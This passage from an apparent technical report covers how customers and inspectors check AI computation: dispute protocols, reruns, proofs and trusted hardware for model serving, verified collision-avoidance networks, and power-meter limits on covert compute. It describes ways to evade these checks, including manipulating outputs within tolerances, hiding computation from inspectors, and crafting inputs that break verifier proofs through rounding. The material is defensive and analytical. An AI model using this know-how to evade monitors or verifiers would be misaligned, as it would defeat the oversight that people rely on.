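Suppose the lender pays a cloud provider to run an agreed open model on each application, and the provider returns a score of 0.7312 for one of them. The provider could have saved money by running a smaller model or by quantizing the weights (storing them with fewer digits). The lender reruns the agreed model on its own GPU and gets 0.7309. It now has to decide whether the difference comes from ordinary rounding or from a cheaper model.

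Providers do differ in practice. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an evaluation of companies that serve Kimi K2, an open language model. Some companies reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on coarse statistics of how the model used software tools. Differences can come from bugs as well as fraud. Karvonen and colleagues also mention a bug that degraded Anthropic's service for weeks before anyone noticed.

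### Equal digits and fixed tolerances

Honest runs differ mainly because they add numbers in different orders. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces the differences to batching and hardware. Providers process several customers' requests together in a batch. A different batch size changes the shape of the matrices, and the software may then choose a different kernel, the small program that carries out an operator on the GPU. One step of an A100's tensor core adds eight products to a running total, while other GPU generations group the products differently. The circuits that compute exponentials and square roots can also be off by up to two units in the last digit.

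A tiny numerical difference can change a language model's whole answer. If two tokens, or word fragments, have nearly equal logits, rounding can decide which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer depends on that token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always took the most likely token. A customer who required a rerun to match exactly would therefore often accuse an honest provider.

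The lender could instead accept any score within 0.001 of its own, but it would struggle to justify that number, and the provider could argue for 0.002. An honest run of a deep model in a short number format might differ by more than 0.001, while a mildly quantized model might differ by less. According to Karvonen and colleagues, an earlier method called TOPLOC used one threshold for all models and failed to detect small changes such as quantization.

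The verifier sets the error threshold by measuring honest runs. The provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so more than 98% of their tokens match. For each mismatch, the verifier calculates how far the provider's token scored below the verifier's own choice, then averages over many tokens. With 300 tokens, this separated honest runs from a 4-bit quantized model almost perfectly. But honest runs on mixed GPU types varied more, which made a small change in the sampling settings of one Qwen3 model harder to detect. The test also assesses a provider's output in bulk, whereas a rejected applicant cares about one score.

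### How TAO settles a dispute

TAO, the protocol that Yao and colleagues designed, sets a separate tolerance for every operator and examines a run closely only if someone disputes it. It has four phases:

1. **Setup:** The model's owner commits to the weights, the graph (the list of operators and their connections) and the error thresholds. Each commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, in which every hash covers the hashes below it. The root fixes all the weights, and the owner can later prove that one weight matrix belongs to the model without sending the rest.
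2. **Run:** The provider runs the model and sends a coordinator a hash that covers the model, the input, the output, and the hardware and software used. This opens a challenge window. If nobody objects before it closes, the result becomes final and the coordinator releases the payment.
3. **Dispute:** A challenger reruns the model, finds a difference above the thresholds and objects. The provider divides the graph into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger recomputes them and names the first part whose output is outside the thresholds. They repeat this with that part until a single operator remains.
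4. **Ruling:** Both sides have now accepted the operator's inputs. If the provider's output breaks the theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses its deposit. Otherwise, the members of a committee each rerun the operator and vote on whether the output meets the tighter empirical thresholds.

The narrowing takes few rounds because each round discards at least half of the graph. With 1,024 operators, halving takes 10 rounds and splitting into eight parts takes 4. In Yao and colleagues' tests, halving took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run.

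The theoretical bounds come from rounding formulas such as the one for dot products. For softmax, the program subtracts the largest score from the others, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides. If the subtraction leaves an error of ε in a value z, then eᶻ is off by about eᶻ·ε, and computing the exponential adds an error of at most 2u·eᶻ. The sum and the division add further error terms. These are first-order estimates, which ignore products of errors, so a proved bound would need a small allowance for those products.

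To set the empirical thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU and compared the results of every pair. For each operator they recorded the distribution of differences, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum. They kept the largest value seen at each percentile and tripled it. A provider that shifted every number by the largest permitted amount would therefore exceed the threshold at the median.

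### One operator at a time

Worst-case rounding errors multiply from layer to layer, so TAO fixes the disputed operator's inputs before anyone tests its output. Errors from earlier layers then don't enter the calculation, however deep in the model the operator is.

In exchange, the lender learns less about the final score. The challenger accepts earlier parts that are within the thresholds but not necessarily equal, so small deviations could in principle add up. Yao and colleagues observed, but did not prove, that differences between honest runs on different GPUs stay roughly level through the network, typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. An undisputed run is evidence that the provider used the agreed model, but it does not provide an enclosure of the score, which the lender would still need if the score were very close to the lending threshold.

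Language models raise a further difficulty because honest runs can choose different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance, such as taking the first token in dictionary order among those whose logits are within a set margin. Honest runs may still disagree when the gap between two logits is close to that margin. If the margin is 0.01 and the gap is 0.00999 on one chip and 0.01001 on another, the rule applies only on the first chip.

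### What the tests found

Yao and colleagues measured the overhead of disputes on four models: the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large, the language model Qwen3-8B, and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-5. The software settings that TAO requires added 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B. All runs used 32-bit arithmetic, so this figure doesn't include the time a commercial service would lose by giving up the shorter number formats that most large models use.

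For the two transformers, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. On Qwen3-8B, most operators had differences between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ but bounds between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². On ResNet-152, the differences and the bounds were both around 10⁻⁵.

Yao and colleagues then tested whether a dishonest provider could change a model's answer while staying within the limits. The table gives the highest success rate for each model across groups of target answers, from near to remote alternatives.

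| Limit used | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theoretical bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Probabilistic theoretical bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Empirical thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 2.4% that Yao and colleagues highlight therefore depends on the probabilistic bound. If its assumptions about rounding hold, each sum stays within its limit with a probability of at least 99.93%. An operator may compute a million sums, so several hundred honest results could still fall outside their limits. The worst-case bound protects an honest provider much better but leaves far more room for manipulation.

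TAO's worst-case test compares the provider's result with a reference that has its own rounding errors, so the test should double the bound or use a more precise reference. The correction would rarely matter for a transformer, because real errors are so much smaller than the bound.

The zeros in the last row are encouraging, but they come from 1,250 attempts per model with one kind of manipulation, and a better method might succeed. The thresholds also caused no false disputes in 1,000 honest runs, which suggests a false-dispute rate below about 0.3% for similar inputs on the same GPUs.

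### Loose bounds or trusted calibration

The two tests suit different kinds of dispute. Anyone who has the operator's inputs can recompute the theoretical bound without knowing which GPU the provider used or trusting a committee. Yao and colleagues expect it to catch crude cheating, such as a swapped model or undeclared quantization, because the resulting errors are usually far outside the bound. It is weak at catching small, deliberate changes.

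The empirical thresholds are much stricter, but their reliability depends on the calibration. A new chip or a software update can move results from an honest run outside them, and someone must then recalibrate. In Yi and colleagues' experiments on faulty processors, several later errors exceeded the largest one seen in calibration. The vote also needs an honest majority, and a lender whose provider appointed the committee would have little reason to rely on the vote.

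Both tests are useful only if someone checks. Yao and colleagues combine voluntary challenges with random audits and calculate how large the penalty must be. Suppose an honest run costs the provider $1.00 and a cheaper model costs $0.40. If others check 10% of runs and miss 5% of the cheating they check, the provider loses its deposit in 9.5% of dishonest runs. With no false convictions, cheating stops paying when the penalty exceeds

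0.60/0.095 = $6.32.

This calculation covers a provider that wants to save computing time. Yao and colleagues assume that deliberately manipulating an answer costs more than the fee for the run. An applicant seeking a large loan might pay the provider much more than that fee, so the lender would need a higher penalty or more frequent checks.

TAO also requires challengers who have the weights and can afford to rerun the model. It suits open models and regulated settings where authorized reviewers have access. The main alternatives make different demands:

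| Method | How the customer checks | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| TAO | Relies on challengers to rerun the model and dispute bad results | The calibration, the committee's majority and at least one active challenger |
| Deterministic kernels | Reruns the model and compares every digit | Whoever does the rerun |
| Sampled re-execution | Reruns a random share of the work | Whoever does the rerun, and that the sample was random |
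| Cryptographic proof | Verifies a proof without rerunning the model | The cryptography and the verifying program |
| Trusted hardware | Verifies a signed statement from the processor | The chip's manufacturer and its security |

### Deterministic kernels

Requiring identical digits becomes a fair test if the provider fixes the order of every addition. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B matched exactly with these kernels, at an overhead of about 61.5%, and that developers of the SGLang serving software later reduced the overhead to about 34%. Cankaya puts the loss of throughput at about 20%.

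The overhead of batch invariance depends on the kernel and the workload. *CoRun* (2026) found batch-invariant matrix multiplication up to 36.2 times slower than the standard version, while *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead of its own kernels as negligible when the model generates text. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the standard kernels and always uses a batch of 256 slots, which wastes computation when few requests arrive.

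Cankaya's experiments suggest that a provider may not need special kernels. Two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, gave identical digits when he fixed the chip type, the weights, the software versions, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size. The exceptions were some kernels for integer-quantized weights, in which threads add their results in whatever order they finish. Of the conditions he fixed, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one whole number per step.

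The customer doesn't need the same chip either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU. For one type of block in Qwen3-4B, it matched the results of four GPU types bit for bit. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million numbers compared. This weakens Yao and colleagues' premise that differences between GPUs are unavoidable, at least for a provider willing to disclose its set-up. Rounding can also reveal an undeclared change of hardware or software, because such a change usually alters the digits. The program does not yet cover chips from makers other than NVIDIA or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and include most of the leading models.

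*EigenAI* (2026) relies on exact reruns, so comparing the outputs can settle a dispute. This is simpler than TAO's thresholds and committee, but the provider cannot freely change its hardware and software.

### Sampled re-execution

Rerunning everything doubles the computation, so several schemes check only a sample. In *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025) have the provider hash its intermediate results and store the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table whose lookups always find stored items but occasionally match an item that was never stored. The verifier recomputes a random share of the steps and looks up their hashes. Hashes of raw floating-point digits would not match across chips, so the paper also proposes hashing methods that tolerate small variations.

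Suppose a job has 1,000 independent steps and the verifier recomputes 100. If the provider faked 50 steps, the chance of catching at least one is above 99%. If it faked a single step, the chance is 10%. A provider could also do every step correctly and then report a different final answer. To catch that, the verifier must occasionally rerun a whole job and compare the answers.

The verifier's computation grows in proportion to the share of runs it checks. Dallachiesa and colleagues call this share the confidence level, which could mislead a lender. If the verifier reruns 10% of applications, a falsified score for one applicant has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Sampling is much better at catching repeated cheating. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching a provider that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. He estimates that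 between tens and hundreds of ordinary processors could do these checks for a very large service.

### Cryptographic proofs

Until recently, cryptographic proofs took too long for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a model with 7 billion parameters.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof of a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, produced in 92.5 seconds on one GPU for about 6.4 cents. Proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation, and one processor core can verify this one in 19 seconds. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits open models. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama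 4 Maverick, which uses 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

Both systems avoid the rounding problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, so every honest run gives the same digits. The customer therefore gets proof about a slightly different model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. A provider could serve such a version openly, but it can't use the proof to defend an answer the original model produced.

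Proving only part of a run takes less time. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, committed to the values between them, and proved five chunks in 1,259 seconds. They always prove the first and last chunks and choose the other three at random. A single false chunk among the remaining 161 therefore has a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of being selected.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes rounding bounds in the proof. The provider runs its usual floating-point software, commits to the intermediate results, and proves that randomly chosen operators stayed within their rounding limits. As in TAO, each check starts from the committed inputs, so errors don't build up from one operator to the next. In calibration runs on five models, all 1.85 million honest blocks of matrix calculations stayed within the limits. The design is at an early stage. One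 proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and a provider that skipped just under half of the computation would pass under the default settings. Stricter settings need more samples and longer proofs.

### Trusted hardware

Trusted execution environments add much less to the running time. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% in throughput on H100 GPUs. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1% to 3% with a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so an independent test would be useful.

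At these speeds, a provider could use trusted hardware for every request, but the customer has to believe that nobody has broken the chip's protection. Dallachiesa and colleagues count four vulnerabilities published in 2024 alone for Intel's SGX, one type of trusted hardware. Song says the method also ties a provider to particular chips. The signed statement identifies the program that ran but gives no bound on its rounding error, so the lender would know which program produced the 0.7312 but not how close it is to the exact score.

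## Where bounds have been used as evidence

Almost every recorded use of a bound as evidence about an AI system is a research demonstration. TAO and the biomedical agents described earlier are demonstrations, as are the four cases below. None of them used a bound to settle a real dispute over a loan application, flight or treaty.

| Case | What the bound covers | Method | Who can check it | Outside checks |
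|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | The advice a network gives over a range of flight situations | Neural network verifiers | Anyone, since the networks are public | Yes, by several research groups |
| Generated control code | Three outputs of steel-rolling programs | Interval arithmetic, a solver and random tests | Anyone with the published code | None reported |
| Power readings | Computation hidden from an inspector | A formula with measured inputs | Researchers with the same type of chip | None reported |
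| AI-found fluid flow | Numbers needed for a proof about a candidate solution | Interval arithmetic, partly rechecked by a proof assistant | Anyone with the certificates | None reported |

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, describes a newer system, ACAS X, and its version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and these networks became the standard test for verifiers.

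According to *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its advice is either "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach similar altitudes determine which of the 45 networks runs.

The networks only approximate the table, so they could give dangerous advice where the table's advice is safe. Katz and colleagues listed ten properties to test for this. Property 3, for example, requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier has to prove this for every combination of distance, angles and speeds in a stated range.

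*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020) compares four methods on four of the networks. Two networks satisfy Property 3 and two violate it. Reluplex needed 231 and 366 seconds for the two proofs but only 2 and 4 seconds to find the violations. The fastest method took 9 and 17 seconds for the proofs.

Interval methods also worked on these networks. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier that reduces the dependency problem by carrying formulas in the original inputs through the layers. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports 125 regions of the input space where a network never gives wrong advice, and another 52 where it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice.

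Outsiders have therefore checked these results unusually well, using different programs over many years, most recently in the 2026 verification competition. But a verdict of "unsafe" means only that a network violates the property as written. If the aircraft will not be at similar altitudes for a long time, "clear of conflict" may be good advice even when the other aircraft is straight ahead. An aviation expert has to decide which properties each network should have.

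A proof about one piece of advice also doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart, because that depends on a whole sequence of advice, how each aircraft responds and sensor errors. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) studies such sequences. Because some ACAS X systems were still in development and not public, its researchers built two open-source stand-ins, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They argue that the methods and lessons apply to real systems, but a proof about a stand-in does not certify the real system.

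In 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was exploring the version with 45 networks. None of these papers reports that a regulator approved an aircraft because of such proofs.

### Control code written by a language model

A bound is easier to obtain when the AI system writes a short program that makes the decisions. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python programs that control hot steel rolling. A mill passes a heated slab between rollers several times until it is thin enough. Before each pass, the program chooses how much to reduce the slab's height (0 to 50 mm), how long to wait (1 to 120 seconds) and one of seven rolling speeds. A list called the action mask shows which choices are currently allowed.

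The researchers audited 174 of these programs, in part by passing the permitted input ranges through each program's arithmetic to check whether its three outputs stay within their limits. For example, the highest-scoring program calculates a waiting time from the difference between the steel's temperature and its target. The temperature lies in [800, 1523] kelvin and the target in [1073, 1273], so the difference lies in [−473, 450]. If the steel is more than 25 kelvin too hot, the program subtracts 25 from the difference, divides by 125 and clamps the result to [0, 1]. It then multiplies by 35 and adds 5, which gives a waiting time in [5, 40] seconds. Otherwise it waits 1 second. The interval that covers both cases is [1, 40], which is within the limits.

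This analysis loses precision, as interval analyses usually do. With a slab thickness in [5, 110] mm and a target in [5, 15] mm, it calculates a remaining reduction in [−10, 105] mm, although a slab should never be thinner than its target. When the analysis finds no limit for a value, it treats the value as unbounded and issues a warning. It could not confirm the limits on height reduction for 55% of the programs.

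A warning does not disqualify a program, because the simulator forces every output into its permitted range before using it. For more than half of the programs, this correction guarantees the limit on height reduction. Under Jülich's rules, an unresolved bound would instead prevent the system from making a claim.

The audit has four other parts. It inspects the code for problems such as forbidden commands and possible divisions by zero, and it sets out 11 requirements specific to steel rolling. A solver called Z3 then tries to prove some of these requirements by showing that no permitted input violates them. The requirements that Z3 can't handle are tested on 207 inputs, 200 of them random.

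Z3 proved three safety requirements for all 174 programs: never roll the slab thinner than its target, never exceed the mill's limit for one pass, and never choose a negative reduction. The proof shows only that every choice the mask allows meets these requirements, so it would also hold for a program that picked allowed choices at random. The audit tests, but does not prove, that the programs respect the mask, and the simulator enforces the mask anyway.

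Proofs about the programs' own logic were less common:

| Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Left to testing | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three safety requirements | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller grains in the steel lead to a longer wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| A higher rolling force leads to a lower speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| A thicker slab leads to a larger reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |

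An earlier version of the audit had "proved" the last requirement for 63 programs. When its translator could not handle a line of code, it kept the variable's old value, so Z3 checked a reduction that never changed. One of the 63 was the highest-scoring program, which sets a reduction of 2.0 mm for a slab 7.00 mm thick but only 0.7 mm for a slab 7.05 mm thick. Another mistake made Z3 compare a fixed formula with itself, which "proved" the grain requirement for all 174 programs. Siboni and colleagues fixed both mistakes, and four others in the audit software, before producing the results in the table.

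The best program also had a fault that none of the 11 requirements covered. In one simulation, it was rolling a slab down to 2 mm and reached 5.400015 mm. The mask allowed a reduction of up to 3.4 mm, but 3.400015 mm remained, so the program did not treat this as the last pass and output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated the same output until time ran out. It failed this way in 5 of 42 unusual test cases.

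A target of 2 mm is outside the range that the audit covered, but the same fault exists within that range. The 0.7 mm request at 7.05 mm is also too small for the simulator to carry out. Siboni and colleagues suggest also requiring the program to reduce the slab by at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass. They ran all their tests in a simulator and don't report a trial in a steel mill.

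### Power readings and hidden computation

If governments ever agree to limit the computation used to train AI systems, inspectors would have to check compliance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification for such an agreement, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. One layer uses sensors outside the chips, such as power meters. An operator can't falsify a meter's readings by changing the software on its chips, but Baker and colleagues warn that this layer still has unsolved technical problems.

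Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much undeclared computation an operator could have run alongside its declared work, given a power meter reading. They assume that the meter is accurate, that the operator ran the computation it declared, and that an inspector has confirmed that computation's number format. The quantity β is the largest amount of undeclared computation that the reading can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period in the declared format. β* is the highest value of β over all the amounts of work that the operator might declare.

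The energy needed for one operation varies, which lets the operator hide undeclared operations. On NVIDIA A100 chips, the declared 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, mostly depending on the numbers the chip was multiplying. The least energy-intensive hidden operations, on 8-bit whole numbers, took 0.51 picojoules. Suppose the operator declares a trillion operations and runs them on data that need only 1.10 joules in total. The inspector has to accept any total up to 2.19 joules, because the declared operations could have used that much. The operator can use the remaining 1.09 joules for about 2.1 trillion hidden operations.

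The power a chip uses apart from computation is uncertain too, by 41.2 watts. This would pay for hidden work equal to another 26% of the machine's capacity. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, the energy limit on hidden work is therefore

2.14h + 0.26.

The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time. The chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations is twice its rate for 16-bit operations, so the time limit is 2(1 − h). As h increases, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls, and they meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In this worst case, the operator could hide more operations than the machine could perform if it spent the whole period on declared work.

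The 1.16 figure is a relaxed bound, because it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the idle power are all at their most favourable for the operator at once. It may be that no real schedule can achieve this. Kimpson and colleagues also built an attack, which hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. They conclude that the true worst case for A100 chips lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

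The lower limit is better supported than the upper one because it comes from a demonstrated attack. The formula for the upper limit is a proved analytic bound, but its inputs are ranges measured on a few chips whose clock speed hardly changed. An operator could choose a lower speed and voltage, which could reduce the energy per operation below the measured range. If the declared operation that uses the least energy took 0.73 picojoules instead of 1.10, the formula would give an upper limit of about 1.28. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the clock could raise the bound.

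They then add further checks and assumptions, each on top of the previous ones:

| Addition | Effect | β* |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting assumptions | Declared operations take 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules | 1.16 |
| The inspector reruns the declared work on its own hardware | The uncertainty in their energy falls to about 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| The hidden work resembles one of two measured parts of a language model | The cheapest hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 |
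| The chip is in use throughout and never cold | The uncertainty in other power use falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

The difference matters for an agreement with a fixed limit. Suppose each machine may use at most half of its capacity, and an operator declares 42%. With a β* of 1.16, the total could be anywhere from 42% to 158%, so the inspector can't tell whether the operator complied. With a β* of 0.059, the total is at most 47.9%, which is within the limit.

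However, an inspector can't achieve 0.059 at present. Rerunning the work helps only if the inspector knows the operator's clock speed, because that speed and its accompanying voltage affect the energy per operation. The chip could report its speed in a way the inspector can trust, the facility could lock the speed, or an antenna could pick it up from outside. None of these options is ready for use, so Kimpson and colleagues write that "no verifier can do this today". Without the clock speed, β* stays at about 1 even if the inspector reruns everything.

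The last two rows are assumptions about the operator rather than checks. The 0.51 picojoules come from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing useful, so it is reasonable to expect useful hidden work to take more. But Kimpson and colleagues measured only two examples of useful work and do not claim that all of it takes at least 2.53 picojoules. The 0.05 in the second row is also an assumption, based on differences of 2% to 3% between chips of the same model. Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter instead of an outside meter, and they have not extended the formula to a data centre with many chips.

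### Mathematics found with AI

In mathematics, an unreliable method can be used to find an answer as long as someone can prove the answer afterwards. Suppose an AI system guesses that the equation x² = 2 has a solution near 1.4145. Interval arithmetic can confirm that 1.414² is below 2 and 1.415² is above 2. Since x² changes continuously, a solution must lie between 1.414 and 1.415, however the system arrived at its guess.

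Researchers are trying to use this approach on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of a frictionless fluid. A long-standing question is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. *Singularity Formation* (2026) illustrates this with a much simpler equation, in which a quantity u grows at the rate u². One solution is u = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. In many singularities, the solution keeps the same shape while its values grow and the region it occupies shrinks. Researchers can then look for this fixed shape, called the profile, instead of following the flow as it approaches the singularity.

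*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026) presents a candidate profile for a fluid that fills all of space. Its companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$* (2026), describes how the work is divided:

1. A neural network searches for a profile. Its training penalizes it wherever the profile fails to satisfy the equations.
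2. The researchers replace the network with splines, which are simple formulas joined end to end and are easier to bound.
3. A program computes rigorous bounds with Arb, a library for interval arithmetic.
4. Lean, a proof assistant, verifies the algebra that the bounds rely on. The first paper also uses Lean to recheck the interval certificates themselves.

The neural network therefore produces a candidate profile but is not used in the proof, which is still incomplete. The first paper concludes only that a singularity would follow if certain parameters stayed close to their expected values. The companion paper describes its framework as preliminary and leaves part of the rigorous certification to later work.

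A complete computer-assisted proof does exist for a related problem, in which a wall surrounds the fluid. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) credits neural networks with first finding the profile for this case. But according to *Singularity Formation*, the proof used a profile that researchers had computed with conventional numerical methods, so the proof did not certify an AI system's solution.

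Papailiopoulos's AI-assisted result on a channel that deletes bits, described earlier, is closer to a finished example. Exact and interval checks already certify its numbers, and only the reasoning around them still needs a full review.

Exact arithmetic can serve the same purpose as intervals. *NeuralCert* (2026) is a system for finding and certifying extreme mathematical constructions. Claude helped write and debug the published software, which carried out the computations. The final bound rests on a certificate in exact arithmetic, which a reader can check without knowing anything about Claude's role.

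AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs through repeated rewriting, usually produces constructions instead of general proofs. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example in which AlphaEvolve proposes centres for circles and a separate checker computes their radius. If a valid arrangement has a radius of 0.1, the best possible radius is at least 0.1. The bound is one-sided because a better arrangement may exist. The checker has to allow for rounding, or the circles might overlap slightly.

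Mathematicians still have to design the checker and prove any general theorem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) expresses the hope that AlphaEvolve will eventually produce a computer-checked proof with each discovery, and reports that this has already worked in rare cases.

### What laws and standards require

Aviation authorities have not yet settled how a developer should show that a neural network is safe enough for an aircraft. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with guidance on how to meet them. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, and that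 EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

The proposal follows an earlier EASA concept paper, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA's framework sets objectives and leaves the choice of tools to developers. A developer could offer a verifier's proof as part of its evidence, but the framework doesn't require interval bounds.

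Industry is writing its own standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the standards bodies responsible, were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development and describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

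Engineers also regard the question as open. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, discuss what the industry must resolve before it can use machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

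The EU's AI Act, which prompted EASA's proposal, matters more directly to the lender because it classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and their instructions must state their accuracy and how the provider measured it. Other articles require technical documentation and automatic logs. The Act doesn't require the lender to prove that an applicant's exact score lies between two limits.

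These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the standard closest to the methods in the earlier sections. It covers how to select and use formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, to assess a neural network's robustness. Adoption is voluntary, and the standard does not specify how narrow a lender's bounds must be or when they would justify a refusal.

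European data protection law also gives people a right to meaningful information about some automated decisions. In *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, Adam and Likas (2023) cite this right as one reason to explain what neural classifiers do. They use interval analysis in reverse, starting from an output and looking for boxes of inputs that could have produced it. A lender could use the same idea to show a rejected applicant which combinations of debt and income would have led to approval.

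## How a published bound can mislead

No law or standard described above specifies which bounds a lender should publish, so a reviewer has to judge each one. A bound that is too wide does little harm, because the reviewer can see that it leaves the decision open. A narrow bound is more dangerous if it is false, or if it is true of something other than what the reviewer assumes.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

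Most neural network verifiers prove statements about real numbers, but they run in floating-point arithmetic without outward rounding. The deployed network also runs in floating point. Rounding errors in either calculation can therefore invalidate the proof.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such false proofs deliberately. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on two small image classifiers:

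1. They took a test image for which MIPVerify had proved robustness and darkened it until the proof only just succeeded.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted image that came closest to changing the label.
3. They changed its pixels at random by up to 2·10⁻⁷ until rounding errors pushed it across the boundary.

They tried this on 64 images with five common implementations of the same network operation. In 82 of the 320 cases, the network gave an image a different label even though MIPVerify had ruled this out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

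*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the radius that a certifier had guaranteed for unaltered test images. So the violations aren't limited to images darkened to the exact edge of a proof, which a defender of the verifier could say nobody submits.

CROWN's loose bounds gave some protection against false proofs. It could not prove robustness for any of the darkened MNIST images (handwritten digits), because they were too close to the boundary. Jia and Rinard then designed a network on which CROWN also produced a false proof. They warn against the obvious fix of verifying robustness to a change of 0.1 but claiming it only for 0.09999, because someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger than any such allowance.

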